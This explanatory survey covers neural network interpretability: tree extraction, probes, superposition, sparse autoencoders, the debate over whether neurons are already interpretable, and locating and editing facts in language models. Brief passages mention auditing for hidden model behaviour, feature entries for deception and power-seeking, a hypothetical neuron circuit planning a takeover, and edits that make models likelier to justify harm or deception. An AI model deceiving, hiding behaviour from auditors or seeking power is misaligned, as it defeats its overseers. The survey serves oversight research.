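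Trepan first replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's predictions. An ordinary tree learner has less and less data as it moves down a tree, but Trepan can generate more. In these experiments, if fewer than 10,000 examples reach a node, it generates inputs that satisfy all the tests above that node and uses the network to classify them. It draws these inputs to resemble the training data, so that the tree is most faithful to the network where real cases are likely to occur. At each step, it extends the tree at the node where the expected gain in agreement with the network is largest.

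Trepan's tests can also take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold". The lender's rule then needs only three tests instead of seven:

- x1 is yes
  - at least 1 of x2, x3 and x4 is yes: approve
  - otherwise: refuse
- x1 is no
  - at least 3 of x2, x3 and x4 are yes: approve
  - otherwise: refuse

The rule that approves anyone with at least ten yeses to 19 questions, which takes an ordinary tree 184,756 leaves, becomes a single test.

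Craven tried Trepan on six tasks, chosen because networks did better on them than ordinary trees. The last two columns show how often the tree agreed with the network on new cases and the average number of tests in the tree.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | Trepan tree accuracy | Agreement with network | Tests in Trepan tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.4% | 93.1% | 94.1% | 9.0 |
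| Heart disease | 84.5% | 74.6% | 83.2% | 96.0% | 10.7 |
| Stress in English words | 87.2% | 80.9% | 83.9% | 91.0% | 26.2 |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 85.0% | 87.4% | 89.1% | 11.7 |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 60.7% | 63.3% | 89.3% | 9.5 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.7% | 91.3% | 96.8% | 11.5 |

On all six, the extracted tree was more accurate than the one C4.5 learned directly from the data, so a network can be useful for training a simpler model. The trees are less readable than they appear from the last column. For example, the promoter trees had about 12 tests on average, but those tests referred to more than 105 conditions.

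The trees are still incomplete explanations of the network. The DNA tree disagreed with its network on 5.9% of cases, or about 1,180 of the 20,000 sequences in the dataset. Craven measured agreement on cases like those in the training data, so his results give little evidence about unusual inputs such as adversarial examples. An auditor looking for a rare hidden exception could also miss it, because Trepan might never generate an input that triggers it.

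### Is every network a decision tree?

A ReLU network also has an exact translation. Aytekin (2022) observed in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* that one can ask of each neuron in turn whether it is on and treat the answers as branches. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree of this kind. Each test compares a weighted sum with a threshold, and each leaf contains the linear rule of one region. The fraud-check network becomes a small tree:

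- u + v is above 0
  - u + v is above 1: output 2 − u − v
  - otherwise: output u + v
- otherwise: output 0

This tree is easy to read, but the number of leaves can double with every neuron. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that M neurons in a related kind of network can represent a tree with 2^M leaves. The network can be much smaller than the tree because many of the tree's branches share the same weights.

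A decision tree that exactly reproduces a neural network can be too large for any computer to store. A network with 784 inputs and a single layer of 100 neurons can have 2^100 regions, each with its own linear rule, and its exact tree then needs at least 2^100 leaves. Software could still write out the path for one image, but the path would contain up to 100 tests, each on a weighted sum of 784 pixels. Someone reading it would be following the network's original arithmetic in a different layout.

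## Features inside neural networks

Following a network's arithmetic from input to output doesn't reveal what the numbers in between stand for. To find out, researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the network has learned to represent, such as a curved edge in an image or a sentence being in French. The lender's neuron A represents a feature because it is on only when an applicant has a clean record, a home and a long-held account. Neuron A is easy to interpret because somebody designed it, but nobody chose the features in a trained network, and researchers disagree about what kind of object to look for.

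### Neurons, directions and curves

The simplest candidate for a feature is a single neuron. A researcher can easily label a neuron that is active only for French text, but many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In one small language model, for example, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

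Another candidate is a direction. The activations of a layer with n neurons are a point in n-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a list of n weights. The weighted sum of the activations shows how strongly the feature is present. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions and combine them by addition, so that the activations h are

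h = f1·d1 + f2·d2 + f3·d3 + …

where each d is a feature's direction and each f is its strength. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls this a natural intuition, since networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications. Every neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum, so it can read a direction in a single step.

Some features may need more than one dimension. A network could represent the days of the week as seven points on a circle, about 51° apart, so that adding three days is a rotation by three steps. No single direction captures this arrangement, because Sunday has to be next to both Saturday and Monday. A researcher who looked only for directions could still find one for each day. Along the Wednesday direction, Wednesday would score 1, Tuesday and Thursday would score 0.62, and the other days would score less. The seven directions would describe the days correctly, but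 the researcher would miss the circle that lets the network add days by rotation.

### What a linear probe shows

A linear probe is a linear separator that takes a network's activations as input. To build one that detects French, a researcher runs sentences in French and other languages through the network, records one layer's activations, and fits a logistic regression to predict whether each sentence is French. If the probe is accurate on new sentences, the layer's activations contain information about the language that a weighted sum can recover.

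In the lender's network, we can try to recover steady income from A and B. The probe "B is at least 0.5" is right for 15 of the 16 applicants. It fails for the applicant who has only a steady income, for whom A and B are both zero. A and B are also both zero for seven applicants without a steady income. Any probe of A and B gives the same answer for all eight, so no probe of any shape could get all 16 applicants right.

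A probe can recover a property perfectly even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose the lender adds a fifth question, whether the applicant lives in a city (x5), and the network has a third hidden neuron, C = max(0, x5), whose outgoing weight is zero. A probe on C recovers the answer every time, but C never affects a decision. To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Here they could set C to any value and every decision would stay the same.

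In a large network, a layer might have 1,600 activations per token. A probe on that layer has 1,600 weights to adjust, normally enough to separate 1,000 examples perfectly even when their labels are random. High accuracy on the examples used to fit the probe is therefore not evidence that the layer stores the property. A probe can also miss a property that the network does store. For example, the network could store it as the exclusive-or of two activations, which no weighted sum can recover.

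The probe's weights can also mislead. A neuron may get a large weight only because it helps cancel noise, like the second channel in Haufe and colleagues' brain recordings. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layman's guide from 2026, describes a simpler method that doesn't fit weights. The method averages the activations over many inputs about cats and takes the direction from zero to that average. This direction shows what the activations look like when the input is about cats, though a classifier that corrects for noise may detect cats more accurately.

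*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* limited its probes to at most k neurons and tested them on more than 100 features. If a probe with k = 1 works as well as one that uses the whole layer, a single neuron is enough to recover the feature. If accuracy keeps rising with k, the information is spread across multiple neurons.

### Three features in two dimensions

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The smallest useful example has three features and two neurons. The directions are 120° apart:

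- d1 = (1, 0)
- d2 = (−0.5, 0.87)
- d3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature back, the network multiplies the two activations by that feature's direction and adds the products. If only the first feature is active, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are (1, −½, −½). ReLU replaces the negative readings with zero, which leaves (1, 0, 0), the original feature values. The same works when either of the other two features is active alone, so the network can store three features in two activations without error.

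Features interfere when two are active at once. If the first two both have strength 1, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are (½, ½, −1), so after ReLU both features appear at half their strength. If the first has strength 1 and the second only ½, the readings are (¾, 0, −¾), so the second feature appears inactive. If all three are fully active, their directions cancel out, and the activations are the same as if none were active.

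The scheme is therefore useful when features are rarely active. If each of three features is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active in only about 1% of the cases where any is active. If each is active half the time, that share is 57%.

Storing more features in the same number of neurons makes their readings interfere with each other more. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes five concepts stored in two neurons and gives an example in which "dog" and "heart" together look like "apple". With five directions 72° apart, one active feature produces a reading of 0.31 for each of its neighbours. ReLU doesn't remove positive readings, so the network also needs a bias of −0.31 to cancel them, which lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.69.

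High-dimensional spaces can fit many more nearly perpendicular directions. Two random directions in 1,600 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.025, where 1 means they are identical. One active feature therefore barely affects the reading of another, but 100 active features together typically add noise of about 0.25.

Superposition would explain why single neurons look confusing. In the three-feature example, the second neuron has a value of 0.87 for the second feature, −0.87 for the third and 0 for the first. Someone who studied only that neuron would find that it responds to two unrelated features, even though each feature has a definite direction.

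### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions, a researcher needs a way to find them without knowing in advance what they are. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to language models in 2023. In its standard form, the autoencoder computes

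z = max(0, W·h + b) and ĥ = D·z + c

Here h contains the network's activations, each number in z is the strength of one dictionary entry, and the columns of D are the entries' directions, each of length 1. The learner adjusts the weights to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(z1 + z2 + z3 + …)

The first part is the error in rebuilding h. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the entries, which pushes most of them to zero. Other versions limit how many entries can be active at once.

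The three-feature example shows why the penalty helps. Suppose only the second feature is active, so h is (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary that contains d2 can rebuild h with a single entry at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. A dictionary that contains only the two neurons' axes and their opposites needs strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ, so training favors the true directions.

The same penalty can also produce a direction that isn't a basic feature. When the first two features are active together, using their true directions gives a penalty of 2λ. But the sum of those directions also has length 1, so using an extra entry for the combination gives a penalty of only λ. If French text about wine is common, the autoencoder may learn an entry for it alongside or instead of separate entries for French and wine. The objective favors short descriptions of the activations and doesn't measure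 how the network uses them.

Researchers usually label an entry by reading the texts that activate it most. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers became less confident in these labels in 2024 and 2025. An entry labelled "God" might also be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection to God. Different teams got different dictionaries from the same model, and the dictionaries generally did no better than simpler methods on practical tasks such as lie detection.

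A dictionary also leaves out part of what the network computes. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing one layer's activations with the autoencoder's version usually makes a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. That estimate relies on extrapolating how performance improves with training. He suspected that many people had missed the problem because papers reported the damage on a linear scale, where a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0, even though the first takes much more training to reverse.

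Experiments on randomly initialized networks are more troubling. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. The usual summary scores, including automated ratings of how well a description fits each dictionary entry, were broadly similar to those for trained models. One possible reason is that language itself contains many sparse features and random weights largely preserve them, so the dictionary would describe the text more than the network. The same researchers found that some entries from trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but a good average score isn't enough to identify them.

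Even a correct label for a dictionary entry doesn't show whether or how the model uses what the entry represents. Probes have the same limitation. Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, included entries related to deception and power-seeking. The researchers who found them cautioned that a model can represent lying without lying itself, for instance while reading a story about a liar.

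Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with its own neurons as with sparse autoencoders. This removed one of the main reasons for building feature dictionaries.

### The cat-and-car neuron

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had been wrong to give up on neurons. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of AI models, and he helped establish the view he now disputes. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

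Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google developed in 2014. In 2020 he, Chris Olah and others described the neuron as a mixture of two unrelated things, cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape, which a pointed cat's face shares with a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron is active for foxes' faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* also mentions V-shaped flames and says that rounded shapes push the neuron's value the other way.

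These extra cases matter because people can find something in common in almost any list. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay sympathetic to Cammarata, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, all of which Italy produces. A label found this way is of little use until it predicts something new. The label "V shape" gives a reason to expect that the neuron will also respond to flames or pool tables, which "cats and cars" does not.

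Cammarata's claim about this neuron has since become weaker. The original essay called it a V-shape neuron, not a cat-and-car neuron. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a summary on the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that a 30 October revision says the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. On that reading, the neuron has several related meanings, and whether they count as one is a matter of judgment.

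Cammarata explains such groupings by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already responds to, then to things related to those. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated. In superposition, by contrast, a network combines features because they rarely occur together, so their meanings need not be related.

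Cammarata also revisits the circuit that first suggested superposition, in which InceptionV1 appeared to store a car feature across several dog neurons. If the network had stored the feature this way, some later neuron should recover it by reading that combination, but he says none does. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

Cammarata's evidence about architecture is stronger because it comes from an experiment. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, almost no neurons in its last layer were interpretable. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary design improvements from later years, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car. In earlier work, a different activation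 function raised the share of a language model's neurons that people could quickly explain from 35% to 60%, although it may have made the remaining features harder to see.

### Why 1.7%, 70% and 90% are not comparable

The essay attracted attention mainly for its figures on language models, which seem to show enormous progress in three years.

| Figure | Model | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | Neurons that an automated method could explain, by its most generous measure |
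| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job, often with small related offshoots |

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, objected that this isn't a like-for-like improvement. The first two figures do concern the same model, an early one from OpenAI with 307,200 neurons. A sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. But the two projects measured different things. In 2023 one language model wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers scored the description by how well another model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. A neuron with one clear meaning would fail if its description was poor or missed its weaker activations. The 2026 figure counts neurons judged to have one main meaning, which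 is a less demanding test.

The 90% figure also counts poles of neurons instead of whole neurons. Neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, multiply two weighted sums after passing one of them, the gate, through a smooth function similar to ReLU. The result can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats the two signs as separate poles. A neuron that is positive for football and negative for cooking therefore has two jobs, one for each pole. If 90% of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, 81% of neurons have one job on each side, and many of those could still have two jobs in total. Even a single pole can combine different cases, because the product is positive both when the two numbers are positive and when they are both negative.

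The result also depends on how weak an activation one includes. Cammarata gives the example of a Titanic neuron that responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. He classifies a further 7% of poles as having two related functions and 2–4% as not yet understood, and he warns that all these figures change with the thresholds. In sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures at strong activations, but those samples were small.

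Other ways of counting give quite different answers. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks a neuron's behaviour into small, testable conditions and groups them by meaning. Before a refinement step, it found about five groups per neuron in one layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model. A neuron can have five meanings by this method and one main job by Cammarata's, and both counts can be correct.

### Objections to the essay

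Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata does propose grouping a neuron's two or three meanings together, arguing that they are similar in how the network uses them. That may well be true, but grouping them makes it easier to claim that neurons are clean.

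Nanda's other objection is that even perfect labels for every neuron would not show what neurons do in combination. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The two-neuron network for fraud checks has the same problem. Neuron H counts the true statements, and neuron K is on only when both are true. Neither label includes "exactly one", because that rule comes from how the output combines the two neurons. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so labelling each neuron is only a first step in explaining the model.

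In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linda Linsefors (2026) offers a way to accept part of Cammarata's argument without giving up superposition. In a transformer, each block of neurons reads from a token's list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds to it. In GPT-2 XL the list has 1,600 numbers, and all the neurons write to it, so their contributions have to overlap. Linsefors expects superposition there but not among the neurons, where interference would create too much noise and there is less need for compression. If she is right, individual neurons could be interpretable even though the overlapping features in the residual stream would still need to be separated.

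*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) draws attention to the texts on which researchers test their labels. Interpretability is meant partly to predict harmful behaviour in untested situations, where a label that fits ordinary text may not hold.

### The technical paper

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published the companion paper Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Cammarata is one of its five authors. The paper studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it doesn't directly check the 90% figure for Qwen3-32B. It is also more cautious than the essay and acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed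 acquiring the company or working with it.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. Researchers set the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero on every pass through the model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what activated each neuron and how later parts of the network used its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest.

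They also tested whether AI agents could write accurate descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because the description "ships" would usually pass even if the neuron responded only to shipwrecks. A stricter test switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that they had identified what those neurons respond to most.

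The finding about weak activations may depend on the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks, or 7.8%, and had left one always-on block untouched. In Gemma 3, a family of Google models without separate experts, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%. The share falls as models grow, but the number of neurons rises. The largest Gemma 3 needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest, so a person explaining one of its predictions would have more to read. Bushnaq's warning also applies to the 2.9% limit, since lowering a well-trained model's loss by even a small percentage can take a lot of compute.

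Shone and Dunlap (2026), who did their research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, provided independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

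This result is about single cases, so a neuron could still play different roles in different cases. It also helps explain why facts seem scattered across a network. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, that neurons can help an auditor uncover hidden behaviour.

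### The same output from different internals

Correct outputs give little information about the features that produced them. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply" at the same time. The model wrote only the five numbers. It could have written the same thing if it had ignored the second instruction, so the researchers also examined its activations.

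*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) compares small networks that draw the same picture in different ways. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. One set came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other set with ordinary gradient descent to reproduce the same pictures, including a skull and a butterfly.

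The outputs were practically identical, but the networks responded differently when the researchers changed single weights. In the evolved skull network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another affected an eye. In the trained network, changing a weight mostly distorted the image without regard to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization fractured and entangled, because it splits what should be one concept into disconnected pieces and mixes unrelated concepts together. They suggest that large models may have the same fault, which could limit how well those models generalize, but experiments on networks that draw a single picture can't establish this.

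Fracture can occur even when every neuron has one clear meaning. The loan rule approves 8 of the 16 possible applicants, so a network could store it with eight neurons, each on for exactly one approved applicant. For the applicant who has only a steady income and a home, the neuron is max(0, x1 − x2 + x3 − x4 − 1). The lender approves if any of the eight is on. This network makes the same 16 decisions as the one with neurons A and B, and its neurons are easier to label, but none of them represents the general rule that a steady income needs one other yes. If the lender decided to require two others, it could change B's bias from −3 to −4 in the network with A and B, but it would have to find and remove three neurons in the eight-neuron network.

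## Facts and memorised text in language models

Researchers have looked for ways to correct a single fact in a language model, such as which city the Space Needle is in, with a change as small as the lender's change to neuron B's bias. They first needed to work out where a transformer stores its facts.

### Feed-forward layers as key–value memories

The blocks of neurons in a transformer, which researchers call feed-forward layers, hold about two thirds of its weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each neuron in these layers works like an entry in a memory. Its incoming weights are the key k, and its outgoing weights are the value v. For a token's list of numbers x, the layer computes

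max(0, x·k1)·v1 + max(0, x·k2)·v2 + …

plus biases. The more strongly x matches a key, the more of that key's value the layer adds to its output. The lender's neuron A has the same structure, with (0, 1, 1, 1) as its key and 1 as its value.

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 65,536 of these neurons. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 sentence openings in the training text that activated it most. A graduate student then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25 openings, and found at least one for every neuron. One neuron responded to openings that end with the word "substitutes", and another to openings about television shows. Most patterns in layers 1 to 9 were patterns of wording, while patterns of meaning were more common in the layers above.

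The values were harder to interpret. Each can be converted into a ranking of possible next words, but in layers 1 to 10 the top word almost never matched the word that followed the key's strongest example. In later layers the rate of agreement rose to 3.5%, far above chance (0.0004%) but still low.

The average key had 3.6 patterns, and a typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, so each neuron is not a record of one fact. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also treats these layers as key-value memories, and states its conclusion about their interpretability in its title.

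### Tracing a fact through the network

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the activations that matter when a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The model loses information about the subject and usually gets the answer wrong.
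3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back the clean activations at one token and one layer.

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring activations makes "Seattle" likely again, those activations carried information that the model needed to predict it.

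Meng and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. On average, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single layer's activations at the last token of the subject regained at most 8.7 points, at layer 15. Feed-forward layers accounted for more of this effect than attention did (peaks of 6.6 and 1.6 points). The researchers concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence.

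### Rewriting one fact in the weights

Tracing examines only activations. To test whether the weights of these layers store the facts, Meng and colleagues tried to rewrite the facts with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the outgoing weights of one feed-forward layer as a matrix W that maps any key to a value. Here a key is the pattern of activations across all the layer's neurons, whereas Geva and colleagues use the term for one neuron's incoming weights.

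To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds the subject's key k\* by averaging the layer's activations over several texts that end with "Space Needle". It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing as little as possible about what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be. Finally, it changes the matrix:

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

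The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which directions are common among other keys. The change is a rank-one matrix, which is a column of numbers multiplied by a row.

A matrix with two inputs and two outputs shows the effect. Suppose the first output stands for Seattle and the second for Paris. The Space Needle has the key (1, 0), the Eiffel Tower has the key (0, 1), and W returns every key unchanged. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the edit has to change its output from (1, 0) to (0, 1) by adding (−1, 1). If C treats both directions alike, the edited matrix returns (0, 1) for the Space Needle and still returns (0, 1) for the Eiffel Tower. But if the Smith Tower, another Seattle building, has the key (0.8, 0.6), its output changes from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4), so the edit moves it to Paris too. C⁻¹ reduces such unintended changes by making the edit depend less on directions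 that are common among other keys, but it can't always prevent them.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements. The table shows how often the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and how often it still gave the true answer the higher probability for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected.

| GPT-2 XL | New answer preferred | Same, with reworded prompts | Similar subjects still correct |
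|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Further training of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After ROME edited a model to make the physicist Pierre Curie a medical researcher, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. This claim was not in its training text, so the edit changed more than one stock phrase. The model still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. But 15 volunteers who compared texts from edited models found those from ROME somewhat less fluent than those from a more cautious form of further training. ROME also edits only one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, can edit up to 10,000, according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023).

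### Where tracing points and where editing works

These results seemed to confirm the tracing experiment, because edits worked best on average in the middle layers, where tracing had found the strongest effects. Hase and colleagues made the same comparison fact by fact. If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, an edit at a given layer should work best for the facts that tracing places there.

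"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) tested 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and did not find that edits worked better in layers where causal tracing showed a larger effect. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

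Edits worked at almost every layer Hase and colleagues tested. On a scale where 100% is the largest possible improvement, the average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits to layers 4–9 could override them. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong addition at one layer can outweigh the additions of several others.

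They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt, a task that closely resembles the tracing experiment. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. The tests used short English prompts and two fairly small models, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. Still, tracing shows which activations carry a fact when the model answers. A successful edit shows only that someone can change the answer by intervening in that layer, so it isn't good evidence that the model had stored the fact there.

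### Side effects of edits

Later work found damage that the usual tests miss. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compared a model's answers before and after ROME edits to facts such as one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. A standard test that measures only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" showed almost no change. In longer answers, the edited model often ignored the question and wrote about politics in Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. It also described entertainers as political figures and was more likely to justify harm or deception.

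*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a geometric explanation of how edits distort a model's activations. Activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If they normally vary by about 10 in one direction and 0.01 in another, an edit that adds 0.1 to both is negligible in the first but ten times the normal variation in the second. Later layers then receive values unlike any in training, and the distortions build up over successive edits.

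Researchers therefore need to check more than the edited fact. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how edits that remove memorised passages affect other contexts that need the same words, predictions on random text, and general skills. It also applies 100 edits to one model in three different orders, without undoing any, to see whether the damage accumulates.

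A ROME edit can also be detectable, because it adds a multiple of the same row to every row of the matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how this regular pattern can reveal which layer somebody edited and what kind of fact they changed.

### The reversal curse

ROME's edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. In a database, one row with the columns "landmark" and "city" is enough to look up either from the other.

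Models also often fail to reverse facts they learn in ordinary training. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of Abyssal Melodies is Uriah Hawthorne". Given the description, the model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time, but given the name, it supplied the description only 0.1% of the time. In a test on real celebrities, GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

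The celebrity result is weaker evidence, since the training text probably mentions famous people first much more often, and newer models may do better. The invented facts rule out this imbalance as the explanation, because the researchers controlled the order. The model can easily answer the reversed question if the prompt contains the statement, so the failure isn't one of logic either.

The key–value account suggests why a model that has learned a fact in one order may fail to recall it in reverse. Learning to predict "Uriah Hawthorne" after "The composer of Abyssal Melodies" creates a key that responds to the title and a value that makes the name more likely. It doesn't require a key that responds to the name, but a model can learn one if its training text also states the fact in the other order.

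### How much a model can store

Researchers measure a model's capacity in bits. Identifying one of 200 equally likely cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits, so a model that has learned one person's birthplace from such a list has stored about 7.6 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers on biographies of invented people with randomly chosen birthplaces, universities and employers. Models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. With enough repetition, even transformers without feed-forward layers reached about 2 bits per weight. Training can therefore store facts in attention weights when there are no feed-forward layers, which fits the suggestion by Hase and colleagues that many layers could hold the same fact.

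In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that language models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. They then calculated how many bits the model would save when compressing the strings. With 2,048 possible tokens, each token takes 11 bits to write down without the model. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, it takes only 1 bit, a saving of 10. The total saving grew with the amount of training data until it levelled off at the model's capacity. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised capacity only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

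The figures differ because the models had different tasks. A model trained on random strings only has to continue each string as it appeared. A model trained on biographies has to connect a name with the right employer across differently worded sentences. It also has to learn the wording, which doesn't count towards the 2 bits. Both studies used artificial data, so neither shows how many facts a commercial model stores.

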